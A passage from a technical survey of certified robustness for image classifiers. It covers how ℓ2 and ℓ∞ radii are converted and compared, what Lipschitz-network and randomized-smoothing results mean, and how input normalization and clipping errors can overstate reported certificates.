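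The norm also changes which training method does best. In the same study, IBP and a faster variant were the weakest methods in ℓ2, and the much tighter relaxation of Wong and Kolter was the strongest on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. At large ℓ∞ radii, though, IBP-based training is hard to beat. The likely reason is that IBP works with boxes, which fit ℓ2 balls badly. The smallest box around the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 lets every value move by 36 steps at the same time. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also had to use small ℓ2 radii, 0.75 on MNIST (less than half of 1.58) and 5/255 on TinyImageNet, and report that larger radii made certified training fail.

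### Converting a certificate from one norm to the other

Volume gives no valid conversion between certificates, but containment does, since a proof for one ball covers any ball inside it. A perturbation that changes each of d values by at most ε has a Euclidean length of at most ε√d, so

- an ℓ2 certificate of radius r implies an ℓ∞ certificate of radius r/√d, and
- an ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε implies an ℓ2 certificate of radius ε.

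Neither rule can be improved without knowing more about the classifier, because the smaller ball already touches the surface of the larger one. They touch at the corners of the box in one case and at the points furthest along each axis in the other.

For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so an ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 0.65/255, less than one brightness step. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 111/255, about three times the standard 36/255.

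| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius to cover | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 111/255 (0.435) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 443/255 (1.74) |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 1/255 | 388/255 (1.52) |

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used this conversion to claim ℓ∞ results for an ℓ2 method. They improved randomized smoothing by attacking the smoothed classifier during training and fitting the base network to noisy copies of the adversarial examples. They picked the CIFAR-10 model in their paper with the highest certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 and reported that accuracy as an ℓ∞ result at 2/255. The model certified 68.2% of test images and had a natural accuracy of 86.2%. The best earlier certified accuracy in their comparison was 63.8%, also from smoothing.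 They made the same kind of claim on ImageNet, reporting an 8.2-point improvement over the previous best at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255.

The 68.2% is still higher than the 65.08% that AD-CERT, an IBP-based method, reached at 2/255 in 2026. The two are not directly comparable, because the smoothing certificate is only probabilistic. The smoothed model probably also used extra data. With CIFAR-10 alone, Salman and colleagues certified 73% at a radius of 0.25 and 58% at 0.5. Pre-training on ImageNet and adding a set of unlabelled images raised these to 81% and 63%, and 68.2% at 0.435 fits these higher results much better.

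The conversion works less well at 8/255, which needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At 1.75, the best models of Salman and colleagues certified 25%, about ten points below the best IBP-based networks at 8/255 and fifteen below SortNet. For Lipschitz networks built for ℓ2, the conversion also gives weaker results than ℓ∞ training even at 2/255. CHORD LiResNet certifies 53.5% at 108/255, which covers 1.95/255 in ℓ∞, while the best ReLU networks trained for ℓ∞ certify about 65% at 2/255.

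Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is worse still, because an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 gives an ℓ2 certificate only at 2/255, one eighteenth of the standard ℓ2 radius. An author could attack the network in ℓ2 to estimate its robustness, but the estimate may be too high. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) reports that established attacks overestimated ℓ2 robustness, sometimes by a large margin, especially for provably robust networks and networks adversarially trained in ℓ∞.

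### The other ℓ2 radii in use

Papers on Lipschitz networks usually add 72/255 and 108/255, which are twice and three times 36/255. Some also report a radius of 1, as *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) does under the label 255/255. These extra radii cost almost nothing. If the map from image to logits has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of L, the difference between two logits can change by at most √2 · L per unit of distance, so the certified radius of a correctly classified image is

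r = margin / (√2 · L).

One ordinary pass through the network gives the margin, which determines whether an input is certified at any given radius. For a network with L = 1, certification requires a margin of 0.20 at radius 36/255, 0.40 at 72/255, 0.60 at 108/255 and 1.41 at radius 1. An author who reports only 36/255 has therefore left out results that were already available.

Randomized smoothing has its own set of radii. Salman and colleagues report steps of 0.25 from 0.25 to 2.25 on CIFAR-10, and steps of 0.5 from 0.5 to 3.5 on ImageNet. The noise level σ limits how far such a table can go. The certified radius is

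R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the probability that the base network predicts the winning class on a noisy copy, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In practice a lower bound on p_A, estimated from a sample, takes its place. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image agree, this bound at the usual 0.1% failure rate is only about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The highest noise level in these experiments was 1.0, which puts the ceiling at 3.8, just above the last entry for ImageNet.

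The smoothing radii differ from those for Lipschitz networks. The smallest smoothing radius, 0.25, is 77% larger than 36/255, so comparing the first columns of two tables gives the Lipschitz network a considerable advantage. Hu and colleagues avoid this by testing their Lipschitz network at the smoothing radii. The table below compares their network with the original smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues and with the best smoothing result in Hu and colleagues' comparison.

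| ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues | Best smoothing method | CHORD LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 69.5% |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 65.5% | 52.2% |
| 0.75 | 32.0% | 51.9% | 41.7% |
| 1.0 | 22.0% | 39.8% | 35.1% |

Each column mixes several models because authors commonly pick a different one for each radius. The best smoothing methods beat the Lipschitz network by 5 to 13 points, but the Lipschitz network beats the original smoothing method at every radius shown, and its certificate has no failure probability.

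Some early work on provably robust ReLU networks reportedly used ℓ2 radii of 0.1 and 0.3. These equal 25.5/255 and 76.5/255, which are close enough to 36/255 and 72/255 that a hurried reader could confuse them.

### What one radius means at different resolutions

The ℓ2 size of a uniform change to an image grows with the number of pixels, unlike its ℓ∞ size. If every colour value changes by one step, the ℓ∞ size is 1/255 at any resolution. With d colour values, the ℓ2 size is √d/255, which is 55/255 on CIFAR-10 and 388/255 on ImageNet at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. The same ℓ2 radius therefore allows a much smaller uniform change in a larger image.

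| Dataset | Image size | Values | ℓ∞ radius covered by 36/255 | ℓ2 radius with the same change per value as 36/255 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.65/255 | 36/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.32/255 | 72/255 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.09/255 | 252/255 |

By this measure, a radius of 1 on ImageNet is about as demanding as 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

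Enlarging the input images can raise an ℓ2 certificate without improving the classifier. For example, a CIFAR-10 image can be enlarged to 224 × 224 by copying each pixel into a 7 × 7 block, and a layer in front of the network can average each block back into one pixel. The new classifier makes the same predictions as the old one. The average of the 49 changes in a block is at most their Euclidean length divided by 7, so a perturbation of length r on the large image shrinks to at most r/7 before it reaches the network. An ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 therefore becomes 252/255, or almost 1, while an ℓ∞ certificate would stay the same.

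Real ImageNet photographs contain detail that enlarged thumbnails lack, so the factor of 7 is only a rough guide. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, and a classifier can exploit this by averaging. We should therefore expect larger ℓ2 radii on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

Smoothing papers partly account for this by using a range of radii that starts and ends higher on ImageNet. Papers on Lipschitz networks mostly don't. Hu, Zou and colleagues, in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, used 36/255 on every dataset, "following the conventions in the literature". Their LiResNet certified 33.6% on TinyImageNet and 35.0% on ImageNet, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes and TinyImageNet has 200. More training images and more detail per image probably helped, but the radius must have helped too, since it allows less than a third as much change per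 value on ImageNet.

Starting from an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, the volume formula gives an ℓ2 radius of 62.5/255 for TinyImageNet and 219/255 for ImageNet, so it doesn't justify using one radius for all datasets either.

### Lipschitz-network results at 36/255

The certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks at this radius has improved steadily, as the table shows for CIFAR-10. Apart from the two versions of LiResNet, the names in the table refer to ways of building layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. For instance, a Cayley layer turns an unconstrained matrix into an orthogonal one, which preserves the length of every vector and so has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

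| Network | Natural | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| CPL (2022) | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 73.3% | 65.8% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| LiResNet (2023), with generated images | 82.1% | 70.1% | not given | not given |
| CHORD LiResNet (2023), with generated images | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.6% | 53.5% |

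LiResNet made deeper networks practical by changing the residual block, which adds a layer's input to its output. Ordinary residual blocks put several layers and a nonlinearity on the side path, which makes the Lipschitz bound loose. LiResNet puts a single linear convolution there, so the whole block is linear and its Lipschitz constant is easy to estimate accurately. CHORD LiResNet then added eight large orthogonal layers near the output.

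Much of the jump to 78.1% comes from the training data. Both versions of LiResNet in the table were trained on extra images from a diffusion model, which was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Without generated images, LiResNet certifies 66.9% and CHORD LiResNet 69.2%, so the gain between the two papers is 2.3 points instead of 8. The comparison is a little unfair to the later network, which was tuned with generated images, but most of the 8 points depend on them. Hu and colleagues suggest that these images help because they are easier to classify. Lipschitz networks have trouble fitting even their training set, and hard images use up capacity without making the network more robust. The data pipeline also used some outside information, because a classifier pre-trained on 940 million images filtered out the worst fifth of the generated ones, but on CIFAR-10 this filter added less than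 half a point.

The choice of radius also affects how methods compare. At 36/255, CPL is 0.4 points ahead of AOL, but at 108/255 it is 16 points behind. CHORD LiResNet leads SLL by 12.3 points at 36/255 and by only 2.2 at 108/255. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on Lipschitz networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) decline to rank the designs, partly because the best choice depends on the target radius.

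Two later papers claim further records. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduce BRONet and claim state-of-the-art certified robustness, with experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Its layers use the matrix

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which is exactly orthogonal for any suitable V. Some earlier designs only approximate an orthogonal matrix, by cutting off an infinite series or stopping an iteration early, and Lai and colleagues point out that their layers can end up with a constant slightly above 1. Small excesses multiply. If each of 20 layers had a constant of 1.01, the network's constant could be as high as 1.22, and a certificate computed for 36/255 would really be good only for about 30/255.

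Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, claim the best natural and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Their design updates orthogonal matrices directly during training, replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features, and scales to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. In the abstract, they report a gain of up to 8 points on ImageNet at a radius of 1. This radius is more informative for ImageNet than 36/255, but it also favours LipNeXt, whose advantage is largest there. Any claim to a record at 36/255 also depends on whether the network and its rivals used generated images, which added almost nine points for CHORD LiResNet on CIFAR-10.

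For a new Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10, 36/255 is still worth reporting because nearly all earlier results use it. Results at 72/255, 108/255 and 1 can be computed from the same margins and show whether the gain holds at larger radii. On ImageNet, 36/255 is too small to be very informative on its own, and certified accuracy at a radius near 1 seems a better main result. An author who also wants to claim ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 can add 111/255, since an ℓ2 ball of that radius contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, which at least makes the claim at 2/255 valid.

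## Converting an ℓ∞ radius when inputs are normalized

Code that normalizes its inputs must also divide the radius by each colour channel's standard deviation, with some extra care for pixels near black or white. For example, if the code divides the red channel of CIFAR-10 images by a standard deviation of 0.247, a pixel radius of 8/255 (0.031) becomes 0.127. Code that applies 8/255 directly to the normalized values tests a radius about four times too small.

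### Building the box

Suppose a network expects normalized inputs, with mean m_c and standard deviation s_c for colour channel c. For a colour value x in pixel space, the steps are:

1. Build the interval in pixel space, from x − ε to x + ε.
2. Clip both ends to the valid range. This gives l = max(0, x − ε) and u = min(1, x + ε).
3. Normalize both ends. This gives l′ = (l − m_c)/s_c and u′ = (u − m_c)/s_c.

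The verifier or the training loss then works with l′ and u′.

For example, the red-channel constants in *Pufferfish* (2021), a paper on communication-efficient training, are a mean of 0.491 and a standard deviation of 0.247. At a radius of 8/255, a mid-grey value of 0.5 has the pixel interval [0.469, 0.531], which normalizes to [−0.091, 0.163], with a half-width of 0.127. For a bright value of 250/255, the interval would run from 242/255 to 258/255, but clipping stops it at 255/255. The clipped interval normalizes to [1.854, 2.061], which is about a fifth narrower than the normalized mid-grey interval.

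The general rule follows from normalizing a value before and after a change δ and taking the difference:

((x + δ) − m_c)/s_c − (x − m_c)/s_c = δ/s_c.

The mean cancels, so a pixel radius of ε becomes a normalized radius of

ε′_c = ε/s_c.

The mean still matters for clipping. In normalized space, valid pixel values run from (0 − m_c)/s_c to (1 − m_c)/s_c, which is −1.99 to 2.06 for the red channel above. Clipping to this range after normalizing is equivalent to clipping to [0, 1] before normalizing.

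*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of attacks on classifiers of financial images, describes both options. It defines the radius in pixel space, converts it when the model takes normalized inputs, and clips in whichever space the attack runs. By default it estimates s_c from a random sample of 512 training images, so the value can vary slightly with the sample. A radius fixed in normalized space would then correspond to a slightly different pixel radius each time the images were resampled, which fixing the radius in pixel space avoids.

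Other lengths in the code need the same division. For example, if PGD runs on normalized inputs, its step size must also be in normalized units, and so must the size of the small box that SABR places around an adversarial example.

### Unequal channels

Each channel has its own standard deviation, so one pixel radius usually becomes three different normalized radii. The table lists these radii for common normalization constants and for a shared standard deviation of 0.225, which is close to all three ImageNet values.

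| Constants | s (red, green, blue) | 2/255 becomes | 8/255 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, larger set | 0.247, 0.244, 0.262 | 0.0318, 0.0321, 0.0299 | 0.127, 0.129, 0.120 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller set | 0.2023, 0.1994, 0.2010 | 0.0388, 0.0393, 0.0390 | 0.155, 0.157, 0.156 |
| ImageNet | 0.229, 0.224, 0.225 | 0.0342, 0.0350, 0.0349 | 0.137, 0.140, 0.139 |
| One shared value | 0.225 | 0.0349 | 0.139 |

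Using one normalized radius for all three channels allows a different pixel perturbation in each. With the larger CIFAR-10 set, applying the red channel's 0.127 everywhere allows 8.0 steps in red, 7.9 in green and 8.5 in blue. A proof for this box doesn't cover the full 8/255 ball, because green falls slightly short. The largest of the three radii, 0.129, is safe because it allows at least 8 steps in every channel. However, it allows 8.6 steps in blue, so the method may look slightly worse than it is.

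Some verification methods use a single ε in their formulas. The lower bound that Wong and colleagues derive for the margin contains the term

−ε‖ν₁‖₁,

where ν₁ is a vector with one entry per input value, computed by a backward pass through the network. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute entries, and the formula multiplies the total by one ε. With unequal radii, each entry would need its own factor before the addition.

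Dividing all three channels by the same number avoids this problem. The number need not match the data exactly, since the network's first layer can learn to rescale the channels. With a shared value of 0.225, the two CIFAR-10 radii become 0.0349 and 0.139.

Converted radii are easy to misread. A radius of 0.0349 in a configuration file is about 8.9/255, so a reader who assumes it is in pixel space would mistake a test at 2/255 for one slightly harder than a test at 8/255. If s were 0.25, a radius of 2/255 would convert to exactly 8/255.

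### Two sets of constants for CIFAR-10

The two sets of CIFAR-10 standard deviations in the table differ by about a fifth, although both describe the same images. *Pufferfish* uses the larger set, while Cohen and colleagues use the smaller one. The means are nearly identical.

The smaller values probably come from computing a standard deviation within each image and then averaging over all images, which leaves out differences in overall brightness between images. A single standard deviation computed over all pixels of all images includes those differences, so it is larger.

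Either set works for training a network, and the choice doesn't change what a pixel-space certificate means as long as the code uses the same constants for the images and the radius. Mixing the sets causes an error that is harder to spot than a missing conversion. If the code normalizes images with the smaller set but divides 8/255 by the larger one, the actual pixel radius is 6.5 steps in red and green and 6.1 in blue, instead of 8. Based on the rough slopes in the section on ℓ∞ radii, this could add four to nine points of certified accuracy near 8/255, far more than the margin between the leading ReLU methods at this radius.

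### Making normalization the first layer

The easiest way to avoid these errors is to normalize inputs in the network's first layer, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The network then takes pixel values between 0 and 1, so the radius stays in pixel space.

For randomized smoothing, Cohen and colleagues added noise to the original image and then standardized the noisy image in the first layer of the base classifier. They stated that they did this to report radii in the original coordinates.

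When normalization is the network's first layer, IBP converts the radius automatically, because it multiplies half-widths by the absolute values of the weights at every linear layer. Normalization is a linear layer with weight 1/s_c and bias −m_c/s_c, so an input interval of half-width ε leaves it with half-width ε/s_c, as derived above. The layer adds no slack, because each output depends on only one input.

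Merging the normalization into the first convolution saves a layer. The merged weights are the old ones divided by s_c, and the bias changes to account for the mean. But convolutions often pad the image border with zeros, which represent the mean colour in normalized space and black in pixel space. The merged layer therefore gives different results at the border unless it pads with the mean. Keeping normalization as a separate layer avoids this.

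A benchmark can require every model to take pixel-space inputs. The pretrained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for networks that withstand attacks, take pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1 with no other preprocessing, according to *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023). *RobustBench* (2020) allows ImageNet models with different cropping and resolution but applies the same ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 to all of them, because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately.

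This arrangement also makes a scale mistake easier to notice. If a model already normalizes its inputs and a user normalizes them again, the network receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and its natural accuracy will probably drop. Applying an unconverted radius to correctly normalized images doesn't affect natural accuracy, so that mistake doesn't show up in ordinary test results.

### What happens when the conversion is missing

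The pixel radius that such code tests is the written radius multiplied by s_c. The table lists this product for the standard radii, on the assumption that code for TinyImageNet uses the ImageNet constants.

| Dataset | Radius applied to normalized inputs | Standard deviations | Actual pixel radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | larger set | 1.95/255 to 2.10/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | smaller set | 1.60/255 to 1.62/255 |
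| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | larger set | 0.49/255 to 0.52/255 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3081 | 0.092 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3081 | 0.031 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | ImageNet | 0.22/255 to 0.23/255 |

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error happens to reduce the larger standard radius to roughly the smaller one. The two radii differ by a factor of 3 on MNIST, where the standard deviation is a little under 1/3, and by a factor of 4 on CIFAR-10, where the larger set of standard deviations is close to 1/4.

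The resulting scores can look like a breakthrough. If both training and verification used unconverted radii, an ordinary MTL-IBP network like the one in Mao and colleagues' benchmark could appear to certify about 64% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 8/255, which is 29 points too high. On MNIST, the same error would add about 4.5 points, still much more than the differences between methods at a radius of 0.3.

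The effect is smaller if only the verification code contains the error. The network is then still trained for 8/255, which gives this MTL-IBP network a natural accuracy of 54.28%. Its certified accuracy at the smaller radius cannot exceed 54.28%, but it should be at least about 35%, since any proof at 8/255 also covers the smaller ball.

For a stated radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 or 1/255 on TinyImageNet, the error reduces the pixel radius to less than one brightness step, so the certificate is almost useless as a security claim.

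The opposite mistake is to convert the radius and then apply it in pixel space. With the larger CIFAR-10 set, 8/255 would become a pixel radius of about 32/255 in red and green and 31/255 in blue. Certified accuracy would be very low, and the authors would probably look for a bug. Omitting the conversion improves the reported results, so authors have less reason to investigate. We should therefore expect more published errors to overstate robustness than to understate it.

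Papers don't always state the scale of their radii. *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists CIFAR-10 and gives radii of 0.05 and 0.02 for two kinds of adversarial training, but its description of the setup doesn't specify whether they are in pixel space or normalized space. In pixel space, they equal 12.8 and 5.1 brightness steps, compared with only about 2.6 and 1.0 in normalized space. This ambiguity should affect comparisons within the paper less, since the experiments matched the attacks by the mean squared change to the image. But another author can't safely reuse the 0.05 without finding out which scale it uses.

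### Clipping at black and white

Clipping affects only pixel values within ε of black or white, but this includes most of an MNIST image, since about four fifths of MNIST pixels are completely black. At a radius of 0.3, removing clipping doubles the width of a black pixel's interval, from [0, 0.3] to [−0.3, 0.3].

Wider input ranges produce wider output ranges, by the rule for linear layers above. For example, a unit might take nine black pixels as input, five with a weight of 0.2 and four with a weight of −0.2, and have a bias of −0.4. If each pixel can change by up to 0.3, it can change the unit's weighted sum by up to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

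- Without clipping, all nine pixels can push the unit up or down by 0.06 each. Its value lies in [−0.94, 0.14], so the ReLU that follows may be either on or off.
- With clipping, black pixels can only become brighter. The five positive weights can raise the unit by at most 0.30, and the four negative weights can lower it by at most 0.24. Its value lies in [−0.64, −0.10], so the ReLU is always off.

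In the clipped case, the ReLU outputs exactly zero and adds no uncertainty to later layers. Otherwise, a verifier has to pass on an interval of possible outputs or split the problem into two cases.

Training can remove some of this disadvantage. A first-layer unit that computes ReLU(x − 0.3) outputs zero for a black pixel over both intervals, so a network can learn to ignore the impossible negative values. Clipping probably matters more when the network has had no certified training. It should matter less on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where it affects only values within two steps of black or white and removes at most two steps from each interval.

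Code that describes a box by its centre and half-width needs to recompute both after clipping, because the original image may no longer be the centre. For a black pixel (value 0) and a radius of 0.3, the clipped box is [0, 0.3], with its centre at 0.15 and a half-width of 0.15. If the code reduces the half-width to 0.15 but keeps the original pixel as the centre, the box covers [−0.15, 0.15] and misses half of the valid perturbations.

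A more serious error is to clip normalized inputs to [0, 1]. In the red channel of CIFAR-10, with the larger set of constants, this range corresponds to pixel values from 0.491 to 0.738, so it excludes everything darker than the mean. For a black pixel and a radius of 8/255, the normalized interval is [−2.11, −1.86], which lies outside [0, 1]. Clipping moves both ends to 0, the mean colour. The verifier then proves something about a different image, and the certificate is unsound. If there is any doubt about the scale, it is safer to leave the ball unclipped, since it then contains every valid perturbation.

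### What papers and code document

#### The code of Wong and colleagues

Wong and colleagues released their code as convex_adversarial. Its README, indexed by Ecosyste.ms as *Provably robust neural networks*, lists a bounded_input setting that is off by default and mentions support for an additional box constraint of [0, 1]. Certificates from the default setting therefore cover the unclipped ball. A [0, 1] constraint is correct for pixel-space inputs, but applying it to normalized images would cause the error above.

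The README's main function takes a radius called epsilon and a batch of images, with no stated scale for either. It also calls epsilon an "l1 radius", so a user could think the code measures perturbations in ℓ1. The name probably refers to the ℓ1 norm in the formula for the bound, which appears when the perturbation is measured in ℓ∞. The README's two-dimensional example supports this reading, because it draws the allowed perturbations as squares, whereas an ℓ1 ball would be a diamond.

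#### auto_LiRPA and competition files

auto_LiRPA is a library that computes output bounds for general networks. The example in auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* attaches an ℓ∞ perturbation with a radius of 0.1 to an input tensor. The example specifies no pixel range, so the meaning of 0.1 depends on what the user loads. On pixel-space images it is 25.5 brightness steps, and on CIFAR-10 images divided by 0.25 it is 6.4. A user who puts normalization in the model's forward function can attach the perturbation to the original image and avoid the ambiguity.

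The auto_LiRPA documentation also gives a command for verifying a pretrained CIFAR-10 network, with the radius written as 0.03137254901961. This is 8/255 rounded to 14 decimal places, so the user supplies the standard pixel-space radius. The script would have to do any conversion for normalized inputs.

Shi and colleagues built their training code on this library and normalize CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet images. To compare their results with randomized smoothing, they multiply 8/255 by √3072 to get an ℓ2 radius of 1.739, which they compare with smoothing results at 1.5 and 1.75. This calculation makes sense only if they interpret 8/255 as a radius in pixel space.

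Verification tools can also use bounds on each input instead of a radius. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses a file format called VNN-LIB, which can specify a lower and an upper bound for each network input. These bounds can differ between channels and can be clipped to the valid pixel range. The file doesn't specify whether the inputs are normalized, so a reader has to check whether the network includes its own normalization before converting the bounds into brightness steps.

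#### Recent papers

Kaulen and colleagues state that they normalized all datasets, and they give radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 1/255 on TinyImageNet and 0.3 on MNIST. They describe this preprocessing as in line with earlier work, including that of Mao and colleagues, who in fact normalize only CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and do not preprocess MNIST. The difference is harmless if both groups measure the radius in pixel space, as they appear to, given their similar MNIST scores at 0.3.

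A radius written as a fraction of 255 is probably in pixel units, because brightness steps exist only in pixel space. This isn't proof, since code can apply a radius of 8/255 to any tensor, including a normalized one.

An author's reasons for choosing a radius can also hint at whether it applies to pixel values or normalized inputs. *SORA* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, normalizes both training and test images and uses a radius of 8/255 on most datasets. It reduces the radius to 3/255 for the greyscale images of TissueMNIST, to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid altering the true label. Both reasons concern the visible image, so the radius is more naturally read as a distance in pixel space.

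The table summarizes what these papers and documents state about normalization and clipping.

| Source | Normalized inputs | Clipping to valid pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Kaulen and colleagues | all datasets | absent from the definition of the ball |
| Mao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | absent from the definition of the ball |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | absent from the definition of the ball |
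| convex_adversarial README | not stated | optional, off by default |
| auto_LiRPA Quick Start | not stated | absent from the example |
| *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* | optional | yes, in the space where the attack runs |

Readers can't tell from a paper's definition of a ball what its code does. For instance, Mao and colleagues describe PGD as clipping its result to the "valid perturbation set", which could mean the whole ball or only the part of it that contains valid images.

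Authors can check their code by converting the box that reaches the first trained layer back into brightness steps. To do this, they multiply both ends by s_c, add m_c and multiply by 255. For a test at 8/255, the ends for a mid-grey value should be 8 steps below and above it in every channel, apart from rounding. For a black value, the lower end is 0 if the code clips and −8 if it doesn't.

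## Normalization in Lipschitz and smoothing certificates

Normalization is harder to account for in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. Dividing each channel by its own standard deviation turns an ℓ∞ box into another box, and interval bounds allow a different width for each channel. The same division turns an ℓ2 ball into an ellipsoid, which most ℓ2 certificates can't describe because they give a single radius. Multiplying a radius for normalized inputs by the smallest standard deviation gives a safe radius for the original inputs, but on CIFAR-10 this makes the number four or five times smaller.

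### From a ball to an ellipsoid

A perturbation δ of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue part. Normalization divides each part by its channel's standard deviation, so δ′_c = δ_c/s_c. In normalized space, the condition ‖δ‖2 ≤ r becomes

s_red²‖δ′_red‖² + s_green²‖δ′_green‖² + s_blue²‖δ′_blue‖² ≤ r².

After normalization divides each channel c by s_c, an ℓ2 ball of pixel radius r becomes an ellipsoid with half-axes r/s_c. With the larger set of CIFAR-10 constants (0.247, 0.244 and 0.262), a pixel radius of 36/255 gives half-axes of 0.572 in red, 0.579 in green and 0.539 in blue.

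A certificate for normalized inputs usually covers a ball of some radius R in normalized space. In pixel space that ball is an ellipsoid with half-axes R·s_c, and the largest ball that fits inside it has radius R·s_min, where s_min is the smallest standard deviation. This gives two rules:

- A radius R in normalized space guarantees a radius of R·s_min in pixel space.
- To guarantee a pixel radius r, the certificate needs a normalized radius of at least r/s_min, which is 0.579 for 36/255.

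Using the mean or the largest standard deviation instead can overstate the radius. For an image with a normalized radius of 0.54, multiplying by the blue channel's standard deviation of 0.262 gives 36.1/255, just enough to count the image as certified at 36/255. The mean of the three standard deviations gives 34.6/255, and the smallest gives 33.6/255. Changing a single green value by 34/255 is within the first two radii, but the change has a normalized length of 0.546, which is outside the certified ball, so only the radius from the smallest standard deviation is valid here.

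The error is modest for the usual constants. Converting with the largest standard deviation overstates the radius by up to 7% with the larger CIFAR-10 set, and by about 2% or less with the smaller set or the ImageNet constants. For CHORD LiResNet, whose certified accuracy falls by 11.5 points between 36/255 and 72/255, a 7% error would amount to a little under one point of certified accuracy. Using one standard deviation for all channels avoids the error, because normalization then maps a ball to a ball and the conversion is exact.

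### The Lipschitz certificate with normalization

For a network with an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius of a correctly classified image is margin/(√2·L). The √2 appears because the difference between two logits is the inner product of the logit vector with a vector that has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere, and so has length √2. Using the weights of the last layer can sometimes replace √2 with a smaller number. Hu and colleagues point to a tighter version of the certificate by Leino and colleagues (2021). In either version, L has to account for every step from the pixels to the logits.

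Normalization is part of that path. It can stretch a perturbation by up to 1/s_min, and it does so when the whole perturbation is in the channel with the smallest standard deviation. If L is the constant of the layers after normalization, the constant for the full path is at most L/s_min, so the pixel-space certificate is

radius = margin · s_min / (√2 · L).

The full constant can be lower than L/s_min, for example if the network ignores the green channel, which normalization stretches the most. Unless the network is known to have such a property, L/s_min is the safe value. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that the robust radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, so omitting a factor from the constant inflates the radius by that factor.

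Suppose a network with L = 1 classifies an image with a margin of 0.5. On unnormalized inputs, the radius is 0.5/√2 = 0.354, or 90/255, so the image passes at 36/255. If the network takes inputs normalized with the larger CIFAR-10 set, the same margin gives a radius of only 0.354 × 0.244 = 0.086, or 22/255, and the image fails.

The table gives the margin that a network with L = 1 needs at 36/255. The last column shows the pixel radius the code actually tests if it leaves out the normalization factor and accepts any margin above 0.20.

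| Preprocessing | 1/s_min | Margin needed at 36/255 | Radius tested without the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or subtracting the mean only | 1 | 0.20 | 36/255 |
| Rescaling to the range −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 18/255 |
| CIFAR-10, larger set | 4.10 | 0.82 | 8.8/255 |
| One shared value of 0.225 | 4.44 | 0.89 | 8.1/255 |
| ImageNet constants | 4.46 | 0.89 | 8.1/255 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller set | 5.02 | 1.00 | 7.2/255 |

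### Cayley networks with and without normalization

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, trained the same architecture both ways and reported the constant each time. All their networks take inputs between 0 and 1 and do any normalization in a layer. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255, averaged over five runs. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

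| | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 1 | about 4.1 |
| Training goal | provable robustness | natural accuracy and accuracy under PGD |
| Natural accuracy | 75.33% | 79.87% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 65.13% | 62.02% |
| Certified accuracy | 59.16% | 38.67% |

The bound of 4.1 matches 1/0.244, the reciprocal of the smallest standard deviation. The mean standard deviation would have given 4.0 and the largest 3.8, so the bound seems to follow the safe rule of using the smallest.

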